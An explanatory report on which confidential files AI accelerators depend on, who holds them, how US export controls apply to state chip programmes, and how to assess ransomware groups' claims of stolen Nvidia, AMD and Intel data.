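# Theft and Leakage of Chip Design Files and Firmware, and What It Does for State AI Hardware Programmes

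## Which files an AI chip depends on, and who holds them

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. The firms that design and make accelerators keep many confidential files about them, which contain the source code of the chip's logic, the drawings from which a factory makes it, the settings of the factory's machines, and the software that starts and runs the finished chip. Employees have taken such files to competitors, and hackers have copied them. Extortion groups, which steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victim pays, have claimed many more thefts than anyone has proved.

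Governments care about the theft of chip files because some of them, China's above all, are paying for domestic industries that could make accelerators without foreign help. How much a stolen file helps these programmes depends first on which file it is. Different companies hold the drawing of a server rack and the recipe for etching transistors, and a thief needs very different things to use each, though headlines may call both "chip secrets".

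### From specification to netlist

Chip designers once made their own chips. *The Process Design Kit*, an older article by a design-tool vendor in Semiconductor Engineering, dates the full separation of design from manufacturing to 1987, when Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) opened as the first foundry that only made chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia, AMD and Google design accelerators but own no factories that could make them.

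Work on a new accelerator starts with a specification of what the chip must do and how it connects to other hardware. Architects then build performance simulators, programs that estimate how fast a proposed chip would run a given AI model long before anyone writes its logic. The documents from this stage record the number of arithmetic units, the sizes of the on-chip memories and the links between chips, along with the options the architects tried and dropped.

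Engineers next write the register-transfer-level code (RTL), usually in Verilog or its successor, SystemVerilog. RTL is the human-readable source of the chip's logic and describes how data move between storage elements on each clock cycle. *VeriLoC* (2025) notes that design teams save time by building in third-party components, called IP blocks, such as a processor core or a memory interface. A thief who takes a company's RTL may therefore also get its suppliers' code.

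Alongside the RTL, engineers write verification tests, which check by simulation and mathematical proof that the logic does what the specification requires. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes a course modelled on industrial practice in which students also load the design into a reprogrammable chip to test booting and the interaction of hardware and software, because the whole chip can fail even when simulations of each part succeed. A thief who has the RTL without the tests would have to repeat much of this work before trusting any change to it.

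A design tool then turns the RTL into a gate-level netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. *AutoEDA* (2025) describes the tool translating the RTL into an intermediate form, optimising it to cut delay, and then mapping the result onto standard cells, small ready-made circuits that a foundry provides. Before that mapping, little in the design is specific to any one foundry.

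Chip design tools come from a few vendors, chiefly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. The software normally runs on the designer's own computers, so a vendor does not automatically receive its customers' files, though engineers may send it samples when something breaks. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) point out in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* that an attacker could still copy a design by tampering with a tool program, plug-in or shared library, because these handle intermediate design files that often contain proprietary material. They list 717 possible new attacks on the design flow and rate 60 as highly feasible. These are possible attacks, not recorded thefts, and the three they carried out ran on open-source tools rather than the commercial ones that accelerator firms mostly use.

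### The layout file and the process design kit

Physical design turns the netlist into geometry. *OpenLayout* (2026) calls it the most critical and complex stage and divides it into five steps:

1. Floorplanning divides the chip's area among its large blocks and fixes where the outside connections go.
2. Power planning lays out the grid that carries current to every part.
3. Placement gives each standard cell a legal position.
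4. Clock tree synthesis builds the network that delivers the clock signal everywhere at nearly the same moment.
5. Routing assigns every remaining wire to a metal layer.

A poor choice in the first step undermines the later ones, so engineers repeat the steps many times. The result is the layout file, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip in the GDSII format or its successor, OASIS. Sending the finished layout to be manufactured is called tape-out.

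The foundry uses the layout to make masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer onto a silicon wafer. Modern features are smaller than the wavelength of that light, so the foundry first uses correction software to distort the shapes in the layout so that they print correctly, as Semiconductor Engineering explains. The foundry therefore holds both the designer's original layout and the altered version used to make the masks.

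All five steps require the process design kit (PDK), a foundry's confidential package of rules and component models for one manufacturing process. Shaji (2026), in *Understanding the PDK Generation Process*, lists its main parts as design rules, measured data on memory and logic cells, and data on the unwanted electrical effects of the wiring. *Quantum Chip Paradigm Framework* (2026) describes the PDK as an interface that lets a design team finish a chip under known rules without controlling the factory.

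A chip layout is tied to one foundry. The widths and spacings of its shapes follow that foundry's rules, its layers correspond to manufacturing steps in one process, and its cells are that foundry's cells. On another foundry's process, the chip may be too slow. With a 2-gigahertz clock, a signal has 500 picoseconds to get from one storage element to the next. If the slowest path takes 480 picoseconds, it will take 576 on a process whose gates and wires are 20 percent slower, and the chip will fail at its intended speed. The second foundry may also be unable to print the shapes. From the 20-nanometre generation on, according to Semiconductor Engineering, designers also had to check that a layer could be divided properly among several masks. A foundry with different printing machines will need a different division.

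RTL does not specify a chip's physical layout, so an engineering team can move it to another manufacturing process. The team must map the code onto the new foundry's cells, repeat all five steps of physical design, check timing again and pay for new masks. It must also replace the blocks that exist only as layouts for the old process, such as dense memories and the circuits that communicate with other chips at high speed. The team then tests the manufactured chips and often needs a second tape-out to fix the faults it finds.

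A layout is still worth studying outside its own foundry. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) notes that a netlist can be extracted directly from a GDSII file, and that modern synthesis often leaves traces that help a reader infer the chip's function. Recovering something as readable as the original RTL is much harder, because the names and comments are gone. The paper also describes a more direct abuse, in which a dishonest foundry makes extra chips and sells them.

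Foundries usually release PDKs only under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to *Introduction to the PDKs* on the teaching site SkillSurf. The exceptions it names are SkyWater's kit for a 130-nanometre process, which is many generations behind any current accelerator, and a kit from the German institute IHP. mflowgen's *FreePDK45 and the Nangate Open Cell Library* describes a generic kit for students and researchers that matches no factory's process and cannot be used to make a chip. Foundries share confidential kits with tool vendors as well as chip designers, because both need them. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Process Design Kits* on the Synopsys website, describes that company's work on PDKs with Intel Foundry, whose newest processes are 18A and 14A.

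The PDK leaves out the process recipe, the settings and order of the hundreds of steps that turn a wafer into chips. A designer learns from the kit which shapes the factory will accept, but little about the gases, temperatures and exposure doses that produce them. The recipe largely determines yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a wafer has room for 60 large accelerators, a yield of 30 percent gives 18 usable chips and 60 percent gives 36, at about the same cost per wafer. The foundry keeps the recipe, although its equipment makers know a good deal about the settings of their own machines.

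### Packaging, servers and software

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside it, to run at full speed. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have made nearly all of it. The foundry or a specialist packaging firm joins the memory and the accelerator on a common base, and needs drawings, heat calculations and test data from each side to do so. An article in Semiconductor Engineering discusses who should own the design kit for such a package when no single group has all the knowledge. In practice the firms exchange what they must, so each stores some of the others' secrets.

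*InterPUF* (2026) describes how the range of insiders has grown. When one company did everything, it worried mainly about its own staff. Using a foundry's PDK added the foundry, buying IP blocks added their vendors, and combining separately made chips in one package added the packaging firm. Accelerators now involve all of these parties. Each of these steps sped up design but took away some of the company's control.

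The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server and the server into a rack. Each level has its own drawings, wiring diagrams, cooling plans and parts list. Server assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta work from these files, their suppliers see portions of them, and cloud companies that order thousands of racks often specify changes. More companies probably hold these files than any other confidential files for an accelerator.

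An AI chip also needs software. Firmware is low-level code that runs on the device and starts and controls the hardware. The driver runs on the host computer and lets programs use the chip. A compiler translates AI models into the chip's instructions, and libraries supply fast, ready-made routines for the most common operations. Customers receive most of this software in compiled form, which machines can run but people find hard to read. The maker keeps the human-readable source code unless it chooses to publish it. It also keeps the signing keys, which are secret numbers used to prove that code comes from the maker.

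Contracts differ from firm to firm, so the table below gives the usual holders.

| Files | Who usually holds a copy | Why the spread matters |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture documents, performance simulators | Designer; any design partner; large customers see selected parts | Few copies, but staff can carry the main ideas in memory |
| RTL | Designer; contract design firms; each IP vendor has its own blocks | One theft can expose several firms' code |
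| Verification tests | Designer; outside test contractors | They record intended behaviour and known faults, which helps anyone reading stolen RTL |
| Gate-level netlist | Designer; physical-design contractors | Anyone who has the layout can extract it |
| Layout file | Designer; foundry | It must leave the designer's network before anyone can make the chip |
| PDK | Foundry; its customers; design-tool vendors | A foundry's secret is only as safe as its least careful customer |
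| Masks and mask data | Foundry or its mask supplier | The plates are hard to steal unnoticed; the data are not |
| Process recipes | Foundry; machine makers, in part | A breach at a chip designer will not normally reach them |
| Packaging and HBM integration files | Designer; foundry or packager; memory maker | Each firm stores some of the others' secrets |
| Board and rack drawings, parts lists | Designer; server assemblers; component suppliers; large customers | The widest circulation, often among firms with smaller security budgets |
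| Firmware and signing keys | Designer has source and keys; assemblers may have source for board firmware; device owners have compiled copies | Source code and keys can leak separately |
| Drivers | Designer has source, unless published; users have compiled copies | Possession of a compiled driver is no evidence of a theft |
| Compilers and libraries | Designer has source, unless published; customers have compiled copies and write some routines themselves | Ordinary users already hold much of the material |

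An intruder at a server assembler can thus steal board drawings and firmware images without reaching the chip's RTL. The layout is the most exposed of the valuable files. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) is mainly about sabotage, but a thief could equally well exploit the weak points it lists, which are interception of the file on its way to the foundry and rogue engineers inside.

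### Theft, leak, reverse engineering and purchase

Theft is taking a file without permission, and a leak is a secret reaching people who should not have it. The two often happen together, but a spy can steal a file without leaking it, and an employee can leak one without any theft by leaving a server open to the internet.

The central term in American law is "trade secret". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) apply it to any form of business, technical or engineering information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, and that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property sets very similar conditions, so most chip-making countries have similar laws. The requirement to take reasonable measures explains why companies all along the supply chain sign non-disclosure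 agreements. A designer can give its layout to a foundry and keep it a trade secret, as long as the foundry has a duty to protect it.

The improper means in the statute include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage. A company that acquires a stolen file also commits misappropriation if it knows or has reason to know where the file came from. Someone who receives a secret by accident can become liable by using it after learning what it is, if they learn this before materially changing their position in reliance on it.

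Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful under these definitions. *Reverse Engineering* (2017), from an American Bar Association handbook, reports that the law uniformly accepts reverse engineering, even when the maker used trade secrets to build the item. As far as trade secret law goes, anyone who buys an accelerator on the open market may strip it layer by layer and photograph the circuits, which destroys the chip and can reveal its routing at nanometre scale. A foundry that extracts a netlist from a customer's confidential layout is in a different position because it received the file under a duty of secrecy.

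The ordinary lawful ways to get the same knowledge are to buy chips, license IP blocks, sign for a PDK and, within limits, hire people. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, allows that facts an employee has memorised may be trade secrets, and treats the employee's personal skills separately. An engineer may take skill at spotting yield problems to a new employer, but not the old employer's list of furnace temperatures, whether written down or remembered. Smuggling finished chips breaks export law but need not involve any secret file.

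### State chip programmes and the controls on China's

A state chip programme is a government-backed effort to design and make advanced chips at home. The government may provide investment funds, subsidies or guaranteed orders, while companies do most of the work; in China, Huawei designs Ascend accelerators and the foundry SMIC makes chips for it. The Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Beijing has restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 accelerator while encouraging technology firms to use domestic processors, and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has widened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking items since October 2022. Exporters need a licence to send advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, and to companies with headquarters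 or an ultimate parent in China wherever they operate, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, and capped shipments at half the quantity sold to American customers. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Washington never approved sales of the newer Blackwell generation. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips as well.

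Two days later a new interim rule took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence to supply overseas data centres that rent Chinese-headquartered companies computing power above a threshold equal to roughly 760 H200s, and extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that BIS never enforced. The provisions on foundries matter most for stolen designs. Foundries and packagers must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule narrows the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is not "approved" or "authorized". If the designer has neither status,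 the foundry needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A Chinese firm with a good design, stolen or its own, therefore cannot simply order the chips from TSMC. American licensing also covers HBM, chipmaking equipment and the technology associated with controlled chips, which can include design files, and the Netherlands and Japan restrict exports by their own equipment makers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends until 10 January 2027 a broader rule that extends restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.

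## Checking whether a claimed leak is real

Most news of stolen chip files starts with an announcement by the thieves, or by people who claim to be the thieves. Extortion groups name their victims on dark web pages called leak sites and start a countdown to publication. Many of these groups also use ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, though some now only copy data. A group can put a company's logo on its leak site in minutes without breaking into anything. Trackers such as Ransomware.live then record the listing, so a false claim soon appears in a second place that looks independent of the first.

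### Four standings

The standing of a claim is how well anyone has established it. Four levels cover most cases.

| Standing | What it takes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | Someone says that they hold the files | Everything |
| Sample seen | Outsiders have examined files or screenshots and found them to be of the kind claimed | The total amount, the source and often the authenticity |
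| Confirmed by the owner | The company that owns the files, or a supplier that held them, admits that someone took them | Whatever the admission does not cover |
| Proved in court | A guilty plea, a verdict or a judge's finding of fact | Anything the case did not need to decide |

A claim becomes "sample seen" when the claimant releases material and somebody with no stake in it looks at it. It becomes "confirmed" when the owner or its supplier admits the leak, but a company that says it is investigating has not admitted one. Criminal charges and civil complaints are accusations, so neither counts as proof in court. An American criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff only has to show that the theft is more likely than not.

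A case can skip levels. For example, when an employee copies files for a new employer, the public may hear nothing until prosecutors bring charges, and a sample may never appear. A case can also drop to a lower level, such as when a researcher finds that the "new" files were already on the internet years ago.

Some parts of a claim are often better supported than others. A group may say that it took 500 gigabytes of source code from a chip designer's own servers, but show only ten genuine slides. The source code, the quantity and the break-in at the designer are then still unverified. Headlines usually report the whole claim as if it were as well supported as its strongest part.

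### The checks, in order

The first things to check are who is making the claim and how their earlier claims turned out. How many of a group's listed victims later admitted a theft, and how often the data turned out to belong to someone else, are better guides than the length of the list, which the group writes itself. CyberInsider's *Stormous ransomware claims it has stolen NVIDIA source code* describes how Stormous, a pro-Russian group, claimed to have more than 15 gigabytes of Nvidia source code and customer data in the months after the extortion group Lapsus$ robbed Nvidia in 2022. Stormous had earlier claimed 161 gigabytes from Coca-Cola, which never admitted a theft, although some financial details and passwords did appear on the group's page. It had also claimed the data of 33 million users from the games company Epic, which denied it. Stormous had offered no Nvidia samples when CyberInsider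 wrote, and Nvidia declined to comment. This record justifies doubt but cannot show that the Nvidia claim is false, so its status remains "claimed".

The next step is to check whether samples exist and in what form. Screenshots are the weakest evidence, since the claimant picks them and they lack the metadata that shows who made a file and when. A file listing gives the name, size and date of everything in the archive, which lets an outsider judge its range, though a forger can write one. Actual files allow all the later checks, but handling them risks a misappropriation claim, so engineers at competing chip firms should leave them to outside lawyers or security researchers.

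The third check compares the details of the files with each other and with facts from elsewhere. What to look for depends on the type of file:

- A layout in GDSII format records when someone last changed each cell, along with the cells' names and layer numbers. The dates should fit the chip's known schedule, and the layer numbers should match the foundry's process design kit. A forger without the kit would probably get them wrong, but only the foundry and its customers could tell.
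- RTL from a company's working repository refers to many other files. If the archive includes them, a checker can try to compile the code. A few loose files with familiar names prove little.
- Compiled firmware usually carries the maker's digital signature. A valid signature shows that the maker issued the code, but not that anyone stole it.
- Documents have numbers, templates and part codes that a checker can compare with the manuals a company publishes. The engineers named in them should have worked there on the dates given.

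A careful forger can copy most of this from public material, and genuine marketing slides will pass every test. The evidence is much stronger if the sample contains a detail that nobody outside the company and its partners knew when it appeared, and that a later product launch confirms. The checker may have to wait a year for that confirmation.

The fourth check is whether the data repeats an older leak. If the files are available, a program can quickly compute a hash of each one, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the hashes of files from earlier leaks. Identical hashes mean identical files. Without the files, a checker can compare file names and look at the newest date in the set. If nothing in a "new" archive is dated later than an old leak, the claimant may have repackaged that leak. Old data can also move between gangs. In 2024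 the hacker who had attacked Change Healthcare, an American medical-payments company, apparently took its data to a second extortion group after the first kept the ransom.

The fifth check is whether the files came from the company named or from one of its suppliers. Authentic documents do not settle this, because suppliers hold copies too. The mix of files is a better clue. Board drawings, parts lists and price requests without any RTL or verification tests suggest a server assembler's network. User names, network paths and purchase orders inside the files may identify the machine they came from. Some companies also put a different watermark on each partner's copy, so the owner may quickly know who lost the files and decide not to disclose it. In June 2023 the ransomware group LockBit wrongly named the foundry TSMC as the source of real stolen data and asked for 70 million dollars. TSMC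 answered that the attackers had broken into one of its equipment suppliers, Kinmax Technology, and that the data concerned the initial setup of servers.

The last thing to check is the company's own statement. It helps to separate what each phrase confirms, what it denies and what it does not mention. "Our systems" excludes a supplier's systems. "No indication" means that the investigators have found nothing so far, which depends on how far they have looked. "Limited" does not specify an amount. "Material" is a legal term in the United States meaning important to investors, and listed companies must report a cyber incident to the stock-market regulator within four business days of deciding that it is material. A company that files no report may still have lost files if it does not consider the loss material.

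### The Gentlemen and Nvidia, November 2026

On 18 November 2026 a group called The Gentlemen added Nvidia to its leak site. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang* describes a page with Nvidia's logo and stock ticker, a contact address on the encrypted messaging service Tox and the words "DATA INFO – SOON". A countdown with about 234 hours left put the deadline on 28 November. The group had posted no files or screenshots and had not said which systems it had entered or when. Ransomware.live recorded the listing as pending.

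The Gentlemen has a record of breaking into networks. It sells ransomware as a service, which means that its operators write the malicious software and affiliates carry out the attacks, keeping 90 percent of any ransom instead of the usual 80. Check Point Research's *DFIR Report* (2026) describes an attack by one affiliate that Check Point investigated, and counts more than 320 victims that the group had claimed by April. According to Gulf News' *Nvidia gets a 10-day 'ransomware' countdown* (2026), Check Point attributed 13 percent of the world's publicly reported ransomware attacks in October to The Gentlemen. Business Today's *Hackers put Nvidia on a 10 day countdown* lists the payments company MoneyGram and the defence contractor Indra among the group's reported victims.

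The Gentlemen's published claims about its victims are less reliable. By November, Ransomware.live had recorded 1,123 claimed victims, which works out at nearly four new ones a day since April. Nobody has verified that total. Aras Nazarovas, a researcher at the security news site Cybernews, said the group had exaggerated claims, named the wrong victims and reused stolen data. He thought the Nvidia listing would turn out to be "either misattributed data, or a small, relatively inconsequential breach" (Matthews, 2026, *Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia*, Newsweek). He based this only on the group's record, because it had not yet shown any evidence.

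Leaked chats suggest how stolen files can be attributed to the wrong company. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* reports that the group reused data from a British software consultancy to attack a company in Turkey. During negotiations, the group told the Turkish company that the intrusion had come through the consultancy and encouraged it to consider suing. Such a group could use one firm's files to pressure a richer business partner, and might list as the victim whichever of the two it thought more likely to pay.

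Nvidia replied within days that it was investigating an incident that might have affected a third-party partner, and that it had found no indication that its own systems or networks were affected. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach*, treated this only as confirmation of an investigation. The statement makes a supplier breach more likely, since Nvidia had some reason to mention a partner. But Nvidia did not name the partner, link the incident to The Gentlemen, or deny that the group has Nvidia files, and its statement would be true even if a supplier had lost every Nvidia drawing it held.

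Accounts of the first samples conflict. Gulf News, in a summary that already included Nvidia's reply, described a listing without files. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that the first screenshots appeared the day after the listing and describes Nvidia-branded engineering documents and specifications for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest data-centre platform. It adds that nobody has independently confirmed that they are authentic. Since Nvidia has published a good deal about Vera Rubin, a page of specifications could be secret, copied from a public presentation or a mixture of both.

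Infobae's *Un grupo de ransomware afirma haber robado 650 GB de datos* (2026), citing the British technology news site The Register, reports that The Gentlemen apparently received no payment by the 28 November deadline and then released more samples. No researcher seems to have published a file-by-file check of them. The claim therefore counts as "sample seen" for some engineering documents with Nvidia's name on them. The rest, including any intrusion into Nvidia's own network, is still only claimed.

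### INC Ransom and Nvidia, December 2026

On 3 December another group, INC Ransom, said it had about 650 gigabytes of Nvidia data from projects dating from 2019 to 2026. It gave Nvidia 21 days to respond, until about 24 December, but did not say how it had entered Nvidia's systems or how much money it wanted. Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers* counts 1,084 victims on INC's own list since 2023, and TechRadar names NHS Scotland and the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general among the largest reported victims. Cybernews also reports that the consulting firm Accenture, one of INC's recent targets, had confirmed a "limited" compromise that same week, so at least one recent victim has partly confirmed INC's listing.

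Cybernews reproduced the group's description of the files, which covers these categories:

- parts lists, CAD drawings, "design kits" and test material
- requests for quotations, proposals, agreements and correspondence
- firmware and debugging material for servers
- drivers, and software under non-disclosure agreements
- software and documentation for Nvidia chips
- technology roadmaps and prototype projects, including Vera Rubin
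- plans for new data centres and the equipment to go in them
- joint projects with Oracle, Meta and other large customers

The firmware in the list belongs mainly to the server around the accelerator. INC names the BIOS, which starts the host computer, and the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control a server remotely. It also names a type of programmable chip that handles jobs such as switching on a board's power supplies in the right order. A server assembler needs all of these. "Design kits" appears next to parts lists and drawings, so it more probably means kits for building boards than a foundry's process design kit. INC does not mention RTL, netlists or chip layouts. It probably does not have them, since mentioning them would help it frighten Nvidia into paying, but "chip related software" is too vague to rule out some valuable code.

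INC also posted 25 screenshots. Rasa Jurgutytė, a security researcher at Cybernews, reviewed them and saw parts lists, comparisons of hardware models, manufacturing information and what she took to be the physical configuration of data centres. Some screenshots had an "NVIDIA Confidential" watermark. The screenshots support INC's description of the kinds of files, but an outsider can learn almost nothing from them about the quantity. If the average file were 5 megabytes, 650 gigabytes would hold 130,000 files, and 25 screenshots would show one file in 5,200.

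Jurgutytė noticed references to Ingrasys, a Foxconn subsidiary that builds servers and supplies Nvidia. These references and the mix of files suggest that a supplier rather than Nvidia lost the files, though Nvidia's own documents would mention its suppliers too. Ingrasys's internal paperwork, such as orders to its own component makers or drawings for customers unconnected to Nvidia, would be much better evidence, but no one has reported finding any. As of 4 December, neither Nvidia nor Ingrasys appeared to have commented on INC's claim.

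INC says its intrusion is new and unrelated to earlier incidents. The Register could not tell whether INC's files were separate from The Gentlemen's or duplicates of them, and TechRadar reports that researchers think INC may have repackaged the same archive. A common origin is plausible because both groups showed Vera Rubin documents within about two weeks. But even a large overlap in files would not show that INC had copied from The Gentlemen, since affiliates can work with more than one group and two gangs can break into the same badly protected supplier separately. Full file listings would help to settle the question. If INC's set contains many files that The Gentlemen's lacks, dated after The Gentlemen's newest, INC probably got its files independently.

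INC's claim is rated "sample seen" for server parts lists, manufacturing documents and data-centre drawings. The 650-gigabyte total, the firmware, the drivers and the intrusion into Nvidia are rated "claimed". If Nvidia or Ingrasys admitted losing files, the kinds of file it named would move to "confirmed". A full release after 24 December would let researchers measure the quantity and run the hash comparison, but would not by itself identify the company that lost the files.

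Many news articles covered the two claims, but very few people have looked at the evidence. Infobae relied mainly on The Register and Cybernews, and TechRadar on The Register. The security researcher Dominic Alvieri, who drew attention to the first listing, doubted INC's claim that the data threatened national security and said the group had to say such things if it hoped to get paid.

### Two claims against AMD

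AMD, which designs the Instinct accelerators that compete with Nvidia's, has faced two well-known claims that its data was stolen. The first came in June 2022 from RansomHouse, a group that calls itself a mediator and says its partners do the hacking. RansomHouse was only months old, but the African supermarket chain Shoprite, one of its claimed victims, had just disclosed a breach. The second came in June 2024 from IntelBroker, a hacker who sold data on a criminal forum. IntelBroker had stolen real data before, including from a website for experts run by Europol, the European Union's police agency, which confirmed the breach.

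| | RansomHouse, 2022 | IntelBroker, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | About 450 gigabytes from AMD's network, including research and financial data | Plans for future products, source code, firmware, specification sheets, finances, employee and customer records |
| Sample | A list of more than 70,000 devices, apparently on AMD's internal network, and staff login details with weak passwords | Screenshots, and some employee records |
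| AMD's response | It knew of the claim and was investigating | Someone had reached a limited amount of information on a vendor's site |
| Standing | Sample seen | Confirmed by the owner for assembly specifications only |

The RansomHouse sample impressed reporters because it included passwords as simple as "password" and "Welcome1". A list of devices and logins, if genuine, is good evidence that someone got into a network but poor evidence that they took chip designs, and nobody has publicly shown RTL or layouts from that theft. AMD does not appear to have published what its investigation found, so outsiders cannot say whether the group had 450 gigabytes of research or a much smaller set of administrative files.

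In 2024 AMD said that it was working with police and a hosting partner to examine IntelBroker's claim. A day later it said it believed someone had accessed "specifications used to assemble certain AMD products" on a vendor's site, and that it expected no material effect on its business. This confirmed a leak, but of files far less sensitive than the source code and future product plans that IntelBroker had advertised. AMD did not deny each advertised item, so the rest were neither confirmed nor ruled out. Its statement about material effects covered only its own business, not how much a competitor could learn from the files.

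American prosecutors charged a British man, Kai West, in 2025 with hacking dozens of victims as IntelBroker, after French police had arrested him. These are accusations, and by themselves they do not confirm anything about AMD's files beyond what the company admitted.

### Believing a false claim, dismissing a true one

In June 2024 LockBit claimed to have stolen 33 terabytes from the US Federal Reserve, and news outlets around the world repeated the claim. The files it later published were genuine but belonged to Evolve Bank & Trust, a bank that the Federal Reserve had recently disciplined, and Evolve confirmed the theft. The claim passed the sample check but failed the check on where the files came from, which few people had made before spreading the story. Other claims are entirely made up. Also in 2024, a group called Mogilevich claimed to have robbed Epic Games, then admitted within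 days that its members were fraudsters. It also said that a buyer had paid 85,000 dollars for data from the drone maker DJI that it did not have, although nobody has verified this.

Likewise, INC's advertisement of proprietary chip software does not establish that a rival now has Nvidia's chip designs. The screenshots that Jurgutytė reviewed concern servers, and a state chip programme that obtained everything INC advertised might still have no RTL to work from.

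People who dismiss a true claim have usually relied on a carefully worded denial. In March 2025 a hacker offered about six million records that, he said, came from Oracle's cloud login servers. Oracle replied that there had been no breach of Oracle Cloud. Several customers then told reporters that the samples matched their own data, and in April Oracle wrote to customers that a hacker had taken user names from two obsolete servers. It said these servers had never been part of "Oracle Cloud Infrastructure", the name of its current cloud service. People who took the first reply as an answer to the whole claim stopped checking too early.

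Readers of the Nvidia coverage could make the same error. TechRadar's article on INC's December claim includes, among its main points, Nvidia's statement that it had found no indication that its systems were compromised. Nvidia made that statement in November, about The Gentlemen, and had said nothing about INC's files. The statement also covered only Nvidia's own network, while its investigation concerned a partner's network.

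## What was in the leaks of Nvidia, AMD and Intel source code

A good way to work out what was in a leak is to keep separate lists of the files the thieves claimed to have, the files they published, and the files the owner confirmed. The lists seldom match. Thieves may advertise files they never had, or hold some back for a private buyer. A company may confirm a theft without naming any files, leaving outsiders to judge from the files they can read. Each entry needs a date, because thieves change their stories from day to day while companies rarely update their first statement.

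### Lapsus$ and Nvidia

Lapsus$ was a loose group of online extortionists that broke into large companies in 2021 and 2022. In late February 2022 it announced that it had spent about a week inside Nvidia's systems, gained administrator rights on many of them and copied a terabyte of data. In 2021 Nvidia had programmed its latest gaming cards to run at half speed when they mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that miners would leave some cards for gamers. Ducklin's *Ransomware with a difference* reports that Lapsus$, in its first published demand, told Nvidia to remove this limiter from its 30 series cards and threatened to leak a folder named "hw" if it refused. On 1 March the group added a demand that Nvidia make its drivers for Windows, macOS and Linux open source "from now on and forever", as ITPro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands* reports. British prosecutors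 later said that it had also asked for money.

The alarming claims concerned the hardware folder, which Lapsus$ put at 250 gigabytes, a quarter of the whole haul, according to Digital Trends. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Employee Data Leaked, Hackers Threaten Trade Secrets* quotes the group's claim to have RTL and layout information for "all recent NVIDIA GPUs", including future revisions. Lapsus$ also claimed to have everything on Falcon, a small control and security processor inside Nvidia's chips. If all this was true, the group had the files that come closest to a complete description of an accelerator.

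It published much less. The first release was an 18.8-gigabyte archive, according to TechPowerUp (2022), or about 2 percent of the claimed terabyte, although the archive was compressed and its contents took up more space when unpacked. The fullest public inventory is in SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*, which the semiconductor research firm published on 3 March 2022. It lists:

- source code for the drivers, including those for data-centre and AI chips
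- DLSS, Nvidia's software for sharpening game images with AI, and Ansel, a screenshot tool
- internal documentation
- AI libraries called NV-Torch and NV-Caffe
- configuration files for two coming generations, Hopper for data centres and Lovelace for gaming
- test and simulation files

Other reports support parts of this inventory. Enthusiasts found enough in the driver source to chart the upcoming Lovelace chips. The press had weaker evidence for DLSS, a screenshot of a folder from an anonymous source. It showed a programming guide and C++ files that seemed to belong to version 2.2, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Hackers Stole Intellectual Property As DLSS Source Code Leaks Online*. HotHardware also noticed that the data mentioned an architecture called Blackwell, which Nvidia announced two years later, so at least some of the material came from people who knew its plans.

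Lapsus$ also released the email addresses and password hashes of 71,355 employee accounts. Attackers can recover a weak password from its hash by guessing. Nvidia had about 20,000 employees, so KitGuru's *Cyber attackers leak Nvidia employee credentials* concludes that the set probably included former staff and duplicates. Accounts differ on whether the credentials came with the first archive or later. Two code-signing certificates, which had expired in 2014 and 2018, also leaked.

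Nvidia said it had learned of the incident on 23 February and that the attacker had taken "employee credentials and some Nvidia proprietary information" and begun leaking it. The company said it had found no sign of ransomware and expected no disruption to its business. It did not say how much information was taken or whether it included source code.

| Files | Claimed by Lapsus$ | Published | Confirmed by Nvidia |
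|---|---|---|---|
| Whole haul | 1 terabyte | 18.8-gigabyte archive, plus later items | No quantity given |
| Driver and DLSS source | Yes | Yes | Only as "some proprietary information" |
| Hopper and Lovelace configuration files | Yes | Yes | Only as "some proprietary information" |
| Employee credentials | Yes | 71,355 accounts | Yes, without a number |
| Code-signing certificates | Yes | Two, both expired | Not mentioned |
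| Tool to bypass the mining limiter | Yes, for sale | No, only source code that might help to build one | No |
| RTL and layouts in the "hw" folder | Yes, 250 gigabytes | No | No |

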